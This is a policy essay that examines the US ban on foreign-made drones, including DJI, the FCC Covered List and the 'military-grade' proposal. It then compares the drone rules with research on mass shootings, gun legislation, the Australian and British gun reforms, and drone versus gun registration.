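The Chinese company DJI has reportedly held about 80 per cent of the American drone market. In December 2024 Congress added a clause to the annual defence bill about DJI and Autel, a smaller Chinese maker. The clause gave a national security agency one year to decide whether the two companies' equipment posed an unacceptable risk, according to the law firm Pillsbury's guide, *FCC Implements Categorical Prohibition on All Foreign-Produced UAS and UAS Critical Components*. If no agency decided in time, the FCC had to list the equipment anyway.

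DroneXL, a trade site that opposes the ban, calls this a trap, because Congress did not say which agency should audit DJI and made the ban automatic if none did. It reported that no audit took place. Whatever Congress intended, an official who wanted DJI banned had no reason to start one.

With the deadline days away, the White House convened a group of agencies, which found on 21 December 2025 that all foreign-made drones, not only those from DJI and Autel, posed an unacceptable risk, as did their main parts, from flight controllers to batteries and motors. The FCC added them to its Covered List the next day, along with other communications and video equipment made by DJI and Autel. Mayer Brown's *Foreign-Produced UAS and Critical Components Added to FCC's Covered List* (2026) notes that models with existing approvals stayed on sale.

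The Pentagon soon began to make exceptions. In January 2026 it exempted drones that it had already cleared for military buyers, and drones that count as American-made because at least 65 per cent of their parts by value come from the United States. In June it exempted toy drones, which it called "unsophisticated" and low-risk (Shepardson, 2026, *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list*). Foreign companies can also seek approval for particular models, and the Pentagon has granted it to companies that commit to moving production to the United States.

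In a petition filed in court in February 2026, DJI (2026) argued that the FCC had exceeded its legal authority, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process. The FCC asked the court to dismiss the case as premature, because staff had made the decision and the full Commission had not yet reviewed it. In April, DJI (2026) replied that the decision was final in effect, since it had immediately stopped the company from selling new products. The Commission has no deadline for its review, so a company can lose its market long before a judge considers whether the ban was lawful.

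DJI is also challenging the Pentagon's decision to label it a "Chinese military company", which bars it from federal contracts. According to Usen, an appeals court in Washington heard the case, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. DOD*, on 6 February 2026.

### Two proposals to stop sales of approved models

In July 2026 the FCC twice proposed using its new procedure on drones. The first proposal, on 17 July, covers nine companies. The FCC suspects eight of them of selling copies of DJI products under other names. The ninth is XAG, a Chinese maker of farm drones.

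Some of the evidence in the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026) is thin, such as Reddit comments and a Facebook video comparing two remote controls. Much stronger is its evidence that three of the eight companies had sent the FCC application papers that still carried a banned company's branding or referred to a banned company. None of the eight properly answered the agency's letters. XAG asked for more time to find out from the Chinese government whether it was allowed to answer two of the questions. Supporters of the ban could fairly say that this illustrates their concern about companies under Chinese law.

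The FCC released the second proposal on 21 July, and FCC (2026) published it officially on 3 August. It would stop sales of any approved foreign drone on the Covered List with at least one of seven features, which the agency calls "military-grade". One is LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. FCC (2026) gives a military reason for each feature, but most of them also have ordinary uses:

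| Feature | The FCC's concern | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight of 55 pounds (25 kg) or more | Can carry heavy sensors or weapons | Crop spraying |
| Able to spray pesticides | Could spread chemical or biological agents | Crop spraying |
| Thermal camera | Finds people in darkness or under camouflage | Search and rescue, firefighting |
| LiDAR | Maps ground hidden by trees, works without GPS | Surveying, avoiding obstacles |
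| Docking station | Allows flights around the clock | Unattended inspections |
| Designed to carry military equipment | Precision strikes, electronic warfare | None |
| Swarming | Overwhelms air defences | Light shows |

The list would include some popular consumer drones, such as the Air 3S, the Avata 360 and the Mini 5 Pro (Popa, 2026, *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*). The Mini 5 Pro uses LiDAR to avoid obstacles and weighs about 250 grams, the weight at which the FAA starts to require registration. The government would be treating it as military-grade even though its owner may not have to register it.

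The three steps differ in what they forbid:

| Step | Forbids | Leaves legal |
|---|---|---|
| Listing of 22 December 2025, in force | Approval of new foreign-made models | Sale of models already approved |
| Proposal of 17 July 2026 | Import and sale of approved equipment from nine companies | Sale of other companies' approved models |
| Proposal of 21 July 2026 | Import and sale of approved foreign drones with any of the seven features | Sale of approved models without those features, and of American-made drones with them |

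Under all three, people can keep flying the drones they own. Both proposals also exempt purchases for the federal government.

Three groups asked for more time to comment on the military-grade proposal: a drone industry alliance, an organisation of public-safety drone users, and the oil refiners' association, which wanted to find out how many of its members used such drones. In *Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Foreign-Produced Military-Grade UAS* (2026), the FCC refused because it said national security required speed, and comments closed on 2 September. Timm's *The "Military-Grade" Drone Ban* (2026), a gun magazine report that likens the seven features to the lists in assault-weapon laws, still described the rule as a proposal on 1 December. If the FCC adopts it, sellers will have 180 days to stop, so sales could continue until at least June 2027.

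### The security case

Supporters of the ban make several arguments, the first about data. A drone records video and its own location, and the agencies warn, in a finding printed in the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), that some foreign governments can compel companies to hand over such information in real time. Chinese drones fly over power stations, bridges and police operations, so the video could be useful to an enemy.

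The agencies also fear losing control of the drones. A manufacturer can change how a drone behaves by updating its software. The agencies argue that in a crisis, a foreign government could order a company to disable the drones that American police and fire services rely on, or use privately owned drones as a swarm.

Another argument for the ban is that a country that cannot build its own drones may run out of them in a war. Cheap commercial drones have caused many deaths in Ukraine and Gaza. CBS News' *FCC banning new foreign-made drones* quotes Michael Robbins, who leads the drone industry's main association, pointing out after the listing that China had already restricted exports of rare earth magnets, which drone motors need. This argument would hold even if every DJI drone were perfectly secure.

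The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, defends the military-grade proposal in particular. FDD (2026) cites DJI's Agras T100, a farm drone that weighs 386 pounds at take-off and can spray up to 40 litres a minute. Russia has used drones to drop chemical agents on Ukrainian positions, so the think tank worries about what an adversary could do if it controlled such a machine.

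The published evidence for these arguments is mostly general. The agencies cite government guidance on Chinese drones, reports from the wars and a think tank's work on drug cartels. Their finding describes no case in which a foreign maker stole data from an American drone or disabled one. DJI complained in December that the government had not released the information behind the decision. The government may have secret evidence, but nobody outside the government can weigh it. The review of DJI that Congress asked for would have been a natural place to test it.

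The wars show that drones are dangerous when soldiers use them as weapons, but they are little evidence of whether a manufacturer in Shenzhen could take over a farmer's drone in Iowa. Russia's chemical attacks are limited evidence for the same reason, because Russia used its own drones. A terrorist who wanted to spray a crowd could buy an American-made sprayer, which the proposal would leave on sale. Where a drone was made matters for data, remote control and supply, but the seven features mostly describe what any pilot could do with it.

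The agencies also list what foreign drones "could" do without estimating how likely any of these harms is, and the FCC gives their finding "particular weight". The FCC does ask the public about costs, but it starts from a Supreme Court statement that no government interest is more compelling than national security. Officials can therefore reach a ban without anyone multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. This looks like probability neglect built into the rules, though the officials may not be frightened.

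### What the ban costs

DJI's low prices make it hard to replace. According to Stanley's ACLU report, *Drones For Them But Not For Us* (2026), the American version of an $800 DJI drone cost three times as much before the ban and performed worse. A volunteer rescue team buying three drones would have paid about $7,200 instead of $2,400. DJI also supplied about 80 per cent of the drones used by American public-safety agencies, and police officials told Stanley that losing access to foreign drones would cripple their programmes.

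DroneXL points out that fire departments, rescuers, surveyors and farmers use thermal cameras, LiDAR, docks and sprayers in their work. The site has also claimed that people will die because of the ban, citing DJI's count of more than 1,000 lives saved by drones worldwide. That is plausible, but the number of deaths is hard to estimate. The count comes from a drone manufacturer, some of those people would have survived without a drone, and existing drones can keep flying. The harm would come gradually, as old drones wear out and small departments cannot afford new ones.

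The FCC tentatively concluded that the military-grade ban would do little economic damage, because the affected drones are a minority of the market and hobbyists rarely fly them. Other parts of the same notice are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The agency proposed a 180-day delay partly because it expected a "large scope" of equipment to be affected. It also predicted substantial new investment in American factories "given the loss of foreign-produced supply", which is unlikely if the loss is too small to hurt buyers.

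CCIA, a technology trade association, estimates that the FCC's recent rules based on place of manufacture will cost American companies and consumers $4.4 billion over five years. Its blog, Project DisCo, argues that a narrower rule could achieve the same security for far less, since a drone made in an allied country does not carry the same risk as one made in China. CCIA is an interested party, and its estimate covers other products besides drones. If the estimate is right, the rules will cost $880 million a year. At $10 million for each death prevented, they would have to do as much good as saving 88 lives a year to justify that cost. The benefits their supporters claim are mostly protecting secrets and building factories, which are much harder to measure.

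Pilot Institute, a drone training school, read all 3,824 legible comments sent to the FCC on the proposal and found that 98.6 per cent opposed the rule as written, according to TechRadar's *The FCC's drone ban brands ordinary consumer tech as 'military-grade'*. People who comment on drone rules tend to own drones, so the comments don't measure national opinion, but almost nobody wrote in to ask for protection. Even Skydio, DJI's main American rival, would not fully endorse the ban, though it stands to gain from it.

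### Drones for police and large companies

Stanley objects because he expects drones to become expensive tools for the police, the military and large companies, while ordinary people cannot buy them or are not allowed to fly them. Police forces have budgets for American drones, and Skydio has already given up on consumers to concentrate on selling to police. Sony and Intel also failed in the consumer market. The Pentagon wants 30,000 small attack drones in the first stage of its purchases alone, and its orders could take up much of what American factories can make.

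Stanley links the ban to other rules with similar effects. New powers to down drones could be used against people filming the police. The FAA has proposed letting companies fly drones beyond their operators' sight, with private firms managing the traffic, and those firms might one day decide whether a delivery or a journalist covering a protest gets priority. Local governments have little power to refuse drone flights, because the FAA controls the airspace. In College Station, Texas, residents fought Amazon's delivery drones until the company left, but Stanley doubts that companies will always give way.

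His best example of what would be lost is a hobbyist in Texas who was flying a cheap camera drone and happened to photograph a river running with pigs' blood from a slaughterhouse. No police force or delivery company was looking for the blood, and the pictures led to criminal charges.

Stanley accepts that drones pose security threats and that there can be good arguments for protecting an industry. His forecast that people will be "unable to buy" drones was premature in March 2026, when shops could still sell every approved DJI model. The toy exemption has since removed the cheapest drones from the ban, but the July proposals would take away some of the models that amateurs use. If American companies begin to make good drones for under $1,000, much of his argument about buying them will fail. He thinks that is unlikely, and the record of companies that have tried supports him.

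### Whether fear caused the ban

The public had little role in the ban. Stanley writes that most Americans are not thinking about drones, and that Congress hears about them mainly from police and industry. The clause on DJI became law in December 2024, during the New Jersey scare, but the House had passed a similar bill that September, two months before the first reports of drones there. If Congress was reacting to fear, it was a fear of China that had been growing for years.

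Vivid events may have affected officials even if there was no availability cascade and voters were not frightened. Footage from Ukraine makes a drone attack easy to imagine, and the agencies' finding refers repeatedly to the World Cup and the Olympics. An official who would be blamed for an attack on a stadium has good reason to dwell on the possibility.

Concern about security explains some of the policy. The government had warned about Chinese drones before the ban, and the Pentagon's decision to exempt toys suggests it was willing to distinguish large risks from small ones. But concern about stolen data does not explain why the ban covers drones from friendly countries, or why hundreds of thousands of Chinese drones are still allowed to fly. Officials could reply that grounding those drones would be far more disruptive than stopping new sales, which at least keeps the problem from growing.

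Rivalry with China best explains the treatment of DJI and Autel. Congress named only Chinese companies. The two remain on the list even if they make drones in the United States, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action* (2025). If the government had wanted only factories and jobs, it could have welcomed the two companies' factories. China's foreign ministry called the listing "discriminatory".

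Protecting American industry best explains the ban's breadth. The agencies' finding openly states that the United States must stop importing new foreign drones in order to build up its own industry, and foreign companies can earn an exemption by promising to move production. Goodwin's *FCC Updates Covered List Based On DoW National Security Determination* (2026) reports that the Pentagon judged the drones it exempted in January to pose no present risk, yet gave the exemption an end date to encourage domestic production. The end date makes more sense as pressure on manufacturers than as protection from drones already judged safe, although the government has since moved it from January 2027 to January 2028. FCC (2026) counted over $4 billion in new money for American drone companies and related manufacturers among the ban's benefits.

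The FCC has also used the list against foreign routers, power inverters and robots. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls the list a "brutally fast" tool that policymakers like because courts find it hard to undo. Few people are afraid of power inverters, so public fear cannot be the common cause of these bans.

The security and commercial motives for the ban are hard to separate, because a domestic drone industry could also supply the army. But they call for different evidence. If the ban is meant to protect data, the government should be able to show that an independent examination of DJI's drones found a weakness that software or limits on their use at sensitive sites could not fix. If it is meant to build an industry, it should be compared with other ways of paying for one, such as subsidies, which would spread the cost across all taxpayers instead of charging it to farmers, rescue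 teams and hobbyists.

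## Mass shootings, gun laws and the comparison with drones

The government banned new foreign-made drones while most Americans were paying no attention. Mass shootings frighten people nationwide and fill the news for days, yet Congress has passed few gun laws in response. Since 2015, owners of small camera drones have had to register with the federal government, while most gun owners do not have to. People on both sides of the gun debate cite this difference but draw opposite conclusions from it.

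### A small share of gun deaths

Guns killed 856,897 people in the United States between 1989 and 2014. Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra, in slides for *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, divide the deaths as follows:

| Type of death | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 474,693 | 55.4% |
| Homicide other than in public mass shootings | 341,112 | 39.8% |
| Accident | 23,407 | 2.7% |
| Lawful killing or war | 8,691 | 1.0% |
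| Undetermined | 8,054 | 0.9% |
| Public mass shooting | 940 | 0.1% |

A shooting counts here as a public mass shooting if the attacker kills at least four other people in one continuous incident unrelated to gangs, drugs, other crime or a family conflict. There were 169 such shootings over 26 years. Together they killed about as many people as guns killed in ten average days, at about 90 Americans a day.

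If legislators went by expected harm alone, mass shootings would hardly affect what they did. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) tested whether shootings affect gun legislation. They collected the 20,409 gun bills introduced in all 50 state legislatures from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law. They then compared the change in a state after a mass shooting with the change in other states over the same period. Suppose a state goes from 16 gun bills to 20 in the year after a shooting, while similar states without one go from 16 to 18. The estimated effect of the shooting is two extra bills, because the other two would probably have been introduced anyway.

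This method works only if shootings happen more or less at random, and they seem to. Of 32 economic, demographic and policy measures, only unemployment helped predict where a shooting would happen. The researchers also ran the analysis 1,000 times with invented shootings, and it found effects no more often than chance would produce.

A single mass shooting raised the number of gun bills in the state by about 15 per cent over the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death added 2.3 per cent. An hour of gun-related coverage on the national evening news in the days after a shooting was associated with 13 per cent more bills, but deadlier shootings get more coverage, and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of coverage from that of the death toll.

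They also estimated that each death in a mass shooting led to as many bills as 125 ordinary gun homicides. That figure is shaky because it comes from dividing by the measured effect of ordinary homicides, which was too small to distinguish from zero, so the true ratio could be very different. The safer conclusion is that legislators responded to mass shootings but not measurably to changes in the ordinary murder rate.

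### Fear that loosens the law

Most bills fail, so the researchers looked separately at those that became law. They paid eight people who did not know the study's purpose to read summaries of the laws and decide whether each one tightened or loosened gun control. In states with Republican legislatures, a mass shooting raised the number of laws that loosened gun control by 115 per cent in the following year. The researchers found no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened it under either party.

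The finding about tightening laws is weaker than it sounds. Two people read each law and agreed on its category only about half the time, so the analysis uses only 37 per cent of the laws. In the slides, the estimated effect on tightening laws in Democratic states is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a third. Shootings that killed ten or more people led to more tightening laws under both parties, but the data include only 11 such cases. The method also can't detect a reaction that happened across the whole country at once, as might have happened after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012.

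Legislators who loosen gun laws after a shooting may be as worried as anyone else, but they see guns as protection. In the year after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, the state allowed teachers to carry guns at school. "It allows the good guys to stop the bad," Representative Chuck Brannan said. Texas expanded a similar programme after a school shooting there. These cases do not fit the usual account of fear and law, in which a frightening event leads to a stricter rule.

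The politics of gun control has changed since 2014. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings* describes a better-funded movement for gun control, which includes Everytown for Gun Safety, a group founded after Sandy Hook. In 2019 the movement helped elect a Democratic legislature in Virginia, which the following year required background checks on all gun sales. In 2020 states passed 42 laws tightening gun rules and 14 loosening them. The doubling of loosening laws may therefore be specific to a period when gun owners were much better organised than their opponents.

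Luca and colleagues warn against concluding that politicians over-react to mass shootings. When the parties are usually deadlocked on an issue, a shocking event may give people a chance to pass a law they have wanted for years. Depending on the law, it may reduce ordinary gun deaths too. RAND (2026), a research organisation that has reviewed 207 studies of 18 types of gun policy, has become more confident that permit-to-purchase laws, which make buyers get a permit first, may reduce homicides. A law that arms teachers, by contrast, can at best help with school shootings.

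### What voters and legislators do

Most Americans would support some new gun rules even without a shooting. In a 2022 Gallup poll, 92 per cent favoured background checks for all gun sales, including 90 per cent of Republicans. Researchers have disagreed about whether shootings change people's views further.

Newman and Hartman (2019) used a 2010 survey of 55,400 people and measured how far each lived from the nearest mass shooting in *Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control*. They estimated that people who lived farthest away, in Alaska, had a 32 per cent chance of wanting stricter gun laws, compared with 39 per cent for people whose own postal area had had a shooting. Republicans and Democrats responded alike. Support varied far more with the local presence of gun shops, differing by about 40 percentage points between the areas with the fewest shops per person and those with the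 most.

David Barney and Brian Schaffner reanalysed surveys that had questioned the same people more than once, and found no overall change in support for gun control. After each shooting, Democrats became more likely to support stricter laws and Republicans more likely to support looser ones, so the shifts cancelled out (Tufts Now, *Why Mass Shootings Don't Lead to Gun Control*, 2019).

In their reply, *Accounting for Pre-Treatment Exposure in Panel Data*, Newman and Hartman (2019) admitted that their data had wrongly included some shootings that happened after the interviews. But they also found that 70 per cent of the people whom Barney and Schaffner's reanalysis counted as newly exposed to a shooting had already lived near another one in the previous ten years, so their views might have changed then. When Newman and Hartman left out everyone who had lived near a shooting in the previous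 five years, exposure raised the odds of supporting stricter gun laws by between 23 and 41 per cent, depending on the method.

That reply is only partly convincing. If earlier shootings were hiding the effect, leaving out people exposed in the previous ten years should make it clearer. In one of the main analyses, the effect instead shrank to 5 per cent and was no longer statistically significant, though few people remained in the group.

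In the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, people interviewed in the two weeks after a mass shooting were on average hardly more likely to support police permits for gun buyers than people interviewed earlier in the same year. School shootings may be an exception, since support was about nine percentage points higher after them among both Democrats and Republicans. But only three school shootings happened during the survey's interviewing periods, so this could be a coincidence.

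After a mass shooting, legislators seem to change their positions on guns even less than voters do. Chen and Kappelman (2026), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, used votes on gun bills from 2011 to 2022 to score 14,585 state legislators on how far they favoured restrictions. They compared 90 legislators whose districts had a mass shooting, 53 shootings in all, with legislators whose districts never had one. The average change was close to zero, and the data rule out all but small shifts. Neither the number of deaths nor whether the attack was on a school made a difference.

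Some legislators told the researchers in interviews that they had wanted to respond. One California Republican said party leaders had warned that speaking about gun control would cost the party a million dollars per tweet in the next election. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm this.

Sandy Hook is a doubtful counterexample. John McKinney, the Republican who represented the town in the state senate, afterwards helped to pass one of the country's strictest gun laws, and his score moved sharply towards restriction. But most of that movement appears in his score for 2012, and the shooting happened on 14 December of that year. Chen and Kappelman also found that legislators without a shooting in their districts made equally large shifts about as often.

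Their measure would probably not show a whole legislature moving together after a shooting, because it ranks legislators against one another and ties the results each year to a fixed scale of general ideology.

The two studies of legislatures are more compatible than they seem, because a mass shooting can change which bills reach a vote without changing how anyone votes. When a shooting puts guns on the agenda, a Republican majority that has long wanted to loosen gun laws does so.

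### Dunblane and Port Arthur

Two other countries reacted very differently to mass shootings in 1996. After a gunman killed sixteen schoolchildren and a teacher at Dunblane in Scotland, Parliament passed two firearms acts that ended private ownership of handguns in Britain. At Port Arthur in Tasmania, a gunman killed 35 people and wounded 23. Australia's governments responded with the National Firearms Agreement, which outlawed automatic and semi-automatic weapons and pump-action shotguns, and the government bought hundreds of thousands of the banned guns from their owners.

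Nobody seriously disputes that the shootings directly prompted the laws in both countries, but researchers have argued for twenty years over what the Australian law achieved.

The strongest evidence concerns mass shootings. The Independent reported that Australia had 13 mass shootings with five or more deaths between 1979 and 1996, in which 104 people died, and none in the twenty years after the law. If shootings had continued at random at the old rate, Australia would have expected about 14 more, and the chance of having none would have been less than one in a million. Attackers can copy one another, so shootings may not be random and the true odds were probably less extreme. Australia has since had mass shootings again, most notoriously the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025.

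Mass shootings had killed about six Australians a year, so the law's effect on other gun deaths matters more. *Australia's 1996 gun law reforms*, a study of the law's first decade, found that gun deaths had been falling before the law and fell at least twice as fast afterwards. The change was clear for suicides but not statistically significant for homicides. Medical Xpress reported a later study in which total gun deaths fell by 3 per cent a year before 1996 and by 5 per cent a year afterwards. Over ten years, the slower rate cuts deaths by about a quarter and the faster rate by about 40 per cent.

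Other researchers have looked at much the same figures and reached different conclusions:

| Evaluation | Finding |
|---|---|
| Baker and McPhedran (2007), in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death* | A significant change in firearm suicides only |
| *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths* | No large effect on firearm homicides or suicides |
| *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (2018) | No detectable effect on firearm suicides among women, and a worse trend among men |
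| Ramchand and Saunders, in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia* | A review: the best evidence is for fewer firearm suicides, mass shootings and killings of women |

The disagreement persists because nobody can observe what would have happened in Australia without the law. Gun deaths were already falling before it passed, and suicides by other methods also fell in the following years, so something other than gun control was also reducing deaths. Australia had so few homicides before the law that even a useful reduction would be hard to detect.

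If the law did save many lives, most of them were probably people who would have shot themselves, although the Port Arthur shooting had little to do with suicide. In responding to a rare and terrible event, the government may have reduced a common harm that got much less attention. Luca and colleagues raise the same possibility for the United States. On the evidence from mass shootings alone, the Australian law would have saved about six lives a year, a modest benefit from buying back several hundred thousand guns.

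### Why one shooting leads to opposite demands

Australians and Britons mostly agreed on the lesson of their mass shootings, while Americans are divided between two. One explanation is cultural cognition, the tendency of people to see things as dangerous when they conflict with their group's values. Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, traces the idea to the anthropologist Mary Douglas and to Aaron Wildavsky, on whom Kuran and Sunstein relied for their account of Love Canal. Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people form beliefs about danger that support the kind of society they want.

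The gun debate involves two risks: too few rules may let a criminal or a careless neighbour shoot you, and too many may leave you defenceless against an attacker. In *More Statistics, Less Persuasion*, Kahan and Braman (2003) proposed that people notice whichever risk fits their values. Some Americans associate guns with self-reliance, the frontier and a father's duty to protect his family, while others associate them with male dominance, racism and the assassinations of the 1960s.

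They tested the idea with answers to the General Social Survey from 1988 to 2000 and placed respondents on two scales. One ran from hierarchical people, who respect traditional authority and roles, to egalitarian people, who distrust them. The researchers measured it with questions on race, homosexuality, the armed forces and the death penalty. The other ran from individualists, who want to be left alone by the government, to solidarists, who think people are responsible for one another's welfare, and used questions about public spending. They then looked at who opposed a law requiring a permit to buy a gun:

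| Outlook | Opposed gun permits |
|---|---|
| Individualist | 44% |
| Solidarist | 9% |
| Hierarchical | 21% |
| Egalitarian | 12% |

These figures compare people who hold moderate versions of each outlook, with other characteristics held constant. Together, the two scales predicted opinions on guns better than party, region or fear of crime. Once Kahan and Braman took outlook into account, being black, living in a city or coming from the South no longer predicted those opinions.

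Kahan and Braman concluded that more studies of whether gun control works would change few minds, because people accept or dismiss a study according to their values. Critics objected in *Fact-free gun policy?* that outlook and background together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in opinions, so facts could still have plenty of influence. Kahan and Braman had written that adding culture explained 25 per cent more of the variation, which is also correct, because the share rose from 6.4 to 8 per cent. Measures of this kind tend to be low when the answer is a simple yes or no, so 8 per cent is a stronger result than it looks, but it cannot support the claim that evidence hardly matters.

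The scales also raise a doubt about cause, because views on the death penalty and welfare spending are themselves political opinions, and it is not very surprising that they go along with opinions about guns. The theory still gives the best account of the laws that followed Parkland. Florida's legislators and gun control campaigners were reacting to the same 17 deaths, and each side saw evidence for the danger it already feared. But if the apparent agreement after school shootings is real, some events can lead people with different cultural outlooks to agree, at least for two weeks.

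### Drones and guns compared

Drones carried little of this meaning in 2015. Few Americans had inherited one from a grandfather, and no political party had a settled position on them. That may be one reason why registration met so little resistance outside the hobby. The two technologies also differ in more concrete ways:

| | Hobby drones in 2015 | Guns |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | None in the incidents that the FAA listed | More than 30,000 a year, over half of them suicides |
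| Benefits | Photography, inspections, search and rescue, recreation | Self-defence, hunting, sport |
| Constitutional protection | None established | The Second Amendment |
| Power of a federal agency to require registration | The FAA relied on an old law covering all aircraft | A 1986 law forbids a general registry |
| Owners | Mostly new, with about 180,000 in the main hobby association | About a third of Americans, with a powerful lobby |
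| Novelty | Few on sale before 2010 | Older than the country |

Guns kill far more people than drones do, partly because there are far more guns, so it is fairer to compare deaths per item. If Americans own a round 300 million guns, 30,000 deaths a year is one death for every 10,000 guns. A million hobby drones would have to kill 100 people a year to be as dangerous.

Between 1989 and 2014, guns killed about 13,000 people a year, not counting suicides and accidents. Defenders of drone rules can reply that the worst drone accident would be a crashed airliner, but drones would have to bring down about 65 airliners a year, with 200 people in each, to kill as many people.

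Comparing the benefits of drones and guns resolves less of the debate than people on either side suggest. A hobbyist who has registered can still photograph a wedding, and a hunter with a registered rifle can still hunt. Benefits therefore matter a great deal in deciding whether to ban something, but much less in deciding whether to require a form and a $5 fee.

Registration might also suit drones better than guns. The FAA wanted it mainly to teach beginners the safety rules, and most drone owners who cause trouble seem to be careless rather than malicious. Most gun deaths are suicides or murders, which safety information will not prevent. A gun register would have to work differently, by helping police trace weapons or by discouraging people from selling guns to criminals. Someone could therefore think that a drone register would do more good per registered owner than a gun register, by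 reducing careless accidents, and still think that guns are the much bigger problem.

### Why hobby drones are registered and most guns are not

The law explains more of the difference between drone and gun registration than the danger of each technology, which explains almost none of it. The FAA could apply an existing aircraft registration requirement to hobby drones, and it had a system running about two months after announcing that it would. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, which enforces federal gun laws, cannot create a general gun registry because the Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 forbids it. An older law does require owners of machine guns and a few other weapons to register them.

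The FAA's legal position was weaker than it claimed. Before the agency issued its registration rule, the Mercatus Center's comment *Clarification of the Applicability of Aircraft Registration Requirements for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* warned that a court might overturn the rule because of the 2012 law protecting model aircraft. A court did overturn it, but Congress soon restored registration.

Hobbyists and gun owners had both persuaded Congress to protect them from federal rules. Congress dropped the hobbyists' protection as soon as it got in the way, but the gun owners' protection has lasted for forty years. This is probably because gun owners are more numerous and more willing to act politically. Luca and colleagues cite research showing that opponents of gun control are more likely than supporters to write letters and give money, and that gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many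 members as the National Rifle Association. Broad support for background checks has had little effect against a smaller group that votes on the issue.

The Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, is only part of the explanation. Even with the amendment in force, four states required owners to register handguns in 2015 and twelve required a licence or permit to own one, according to Motherboard, Vice's technology site.

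The FAA's task was much easier because drones were new. Many of the people it was about to regulate did not own one yet, so they had no old habits to defend. To set up a national gun register, the government would have to find the owners of hundreds of millions of existing guns, many of whom would refuse to register them. More than 400 cities and towns have already passed resolutions against enforcing certain gun laws. That is a reason to regulate a technology early, when it is easier, but doing so can also leave a government with strict rules for something that has hurt hardly anyone.

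### What Canada's gun registry cost

The Mercatus Center used the result of Canada's attempt to register its existing guns as a warning about drones. In 1995 the government estimated that the registry would cost $119 million. It ended up costing between $629 million and $2 billion, for fewer than 8 million guns and fewer than 2 million owners, and Canada later scrapped most of it. The cost per gun was at least $79, and perhaps $250, compared with an original estimate of about $15.

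The Mercatus Center expected drones to be even harder to register, because people build them at home, swap parts, resell them and replace them often. Most of these problems arise only if the government has to track each machine, and the FAA avoided them by registering owners instead.

The Canadian figures are more relevant to guns. At Canada's cost per gun, and ignoring the exchange rate, registering 300 million American guns would cost between $24 billion and $75 billion. The true cost might well be lower, because much of the expense of a registry is setting it up. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the registry would have to prevent between 2,400 and 7,500 deaths to justify its cost. That is between 2 and 6 per cent of the gun homicides the United States would expect over ten years at the average rate of 1989 to 2014. Even a registry as badly managed as Canada's could therefore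 be worth its cost if it worked. It is harder to tell whether it would work, and a large cost overrun is not evidence either way.

### Two lessons from one comparison

A Motherboard writer who had built a drone about 11 centimetres wide argued against the drone registration rule in December 2015. An owner who failed to register a tiny drone risked three years in prison, while someone who moved to New Hampshire could buy an assault rifle without a licence or registration. The article contrasted the "still-mostly-hypothetical danger" from drones with the 36 people a day killed by guns. The contrast is fair, and even understated, since the gun figure appears to leave out suicides. The article's count of 353 mass shootings that year uses a much broader definition than the one used by Luca and colleagues, who found 169 in 26 years.

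Still, if the law treats two dangers inconsistently, one rule may be too strict, the other too weak, or both, so the comparison cannot show that drone registration is absurd. If registering an owner costs a few dollars and does a little good, the lack of a gun register is no reason to abolish drone registration. The writer seems to partly accept this, suggesting that hobbyists would mind registering less if the country dealt with guns first. The comparison is a stronger argument against the maximum penalties, which Congress had designed for drug traffickers.

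Gun-rights writers use the same comparison to argue for fewer rules on both. During the New Jersey drone scare of 2024, Shooting News Weekly wrote that gun-control campaigners wait for unusual incidents and exploit the emotion that follows, and that politicians were now doing the same with drones. It added that criminals and spies would ignore any ban, so it would hurt only honest pilots and the surveyors, roof inspectors and rescue teams who rely on them.

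Research on bills supports the point about unusual incidents, but the point applies to both sides. Republican legislatures passed more gun laws than usual after mass shootings, and the extra ones mostly made guns easier to own or carry. The point about criminals works well against airspace rules, which a hostile pilot can break. It works less well against limits on what shops can sell, because a criminal who wants a banned product has to find someone who still has one. Australia's buyback was meant to make that harder.

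The article also argues that the Second Amendment may protect some drones as "arms", and that a private drone that drops burning thermite is not such a radical idea if eighteenth-century civilians could own warships. Few supporters of hobby drones would want to rely on that argument. Treating drones and guns consistently can lead to rules that most people would find alarming.

Timm likens the FCC's seven "military-grade" features to the lists in assault-weapon laws because he thinks legislators filled those lists with things that looked frightening. The best-known of these laws, the federal ban that ran from 1994 to 2004, covered certain guns by name and any semi-automatic rifle that took a detachable magazine and had at least two of five features: a folding or telescoping stock, a pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash suppressor and a grenade launcher. A semi-automatic rifle fires one shot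 for each pull of the trigger and reloads itself. Of the five features, only the grenade launcher changes what the rifle fires. A manufacturer could remove the bayonet mount and flash suppressor and sell nearly the same gun.

Supporters of such laws answer that a pistol grip can make a rifle easier to control, and that many of the laws also limit magazine size, which directly affects how many people an attacker can shoot before reloading. Listing features is also a practical way to write a law, because "unusually dangerous" is too vague for a shopkeeper or a court to apply.

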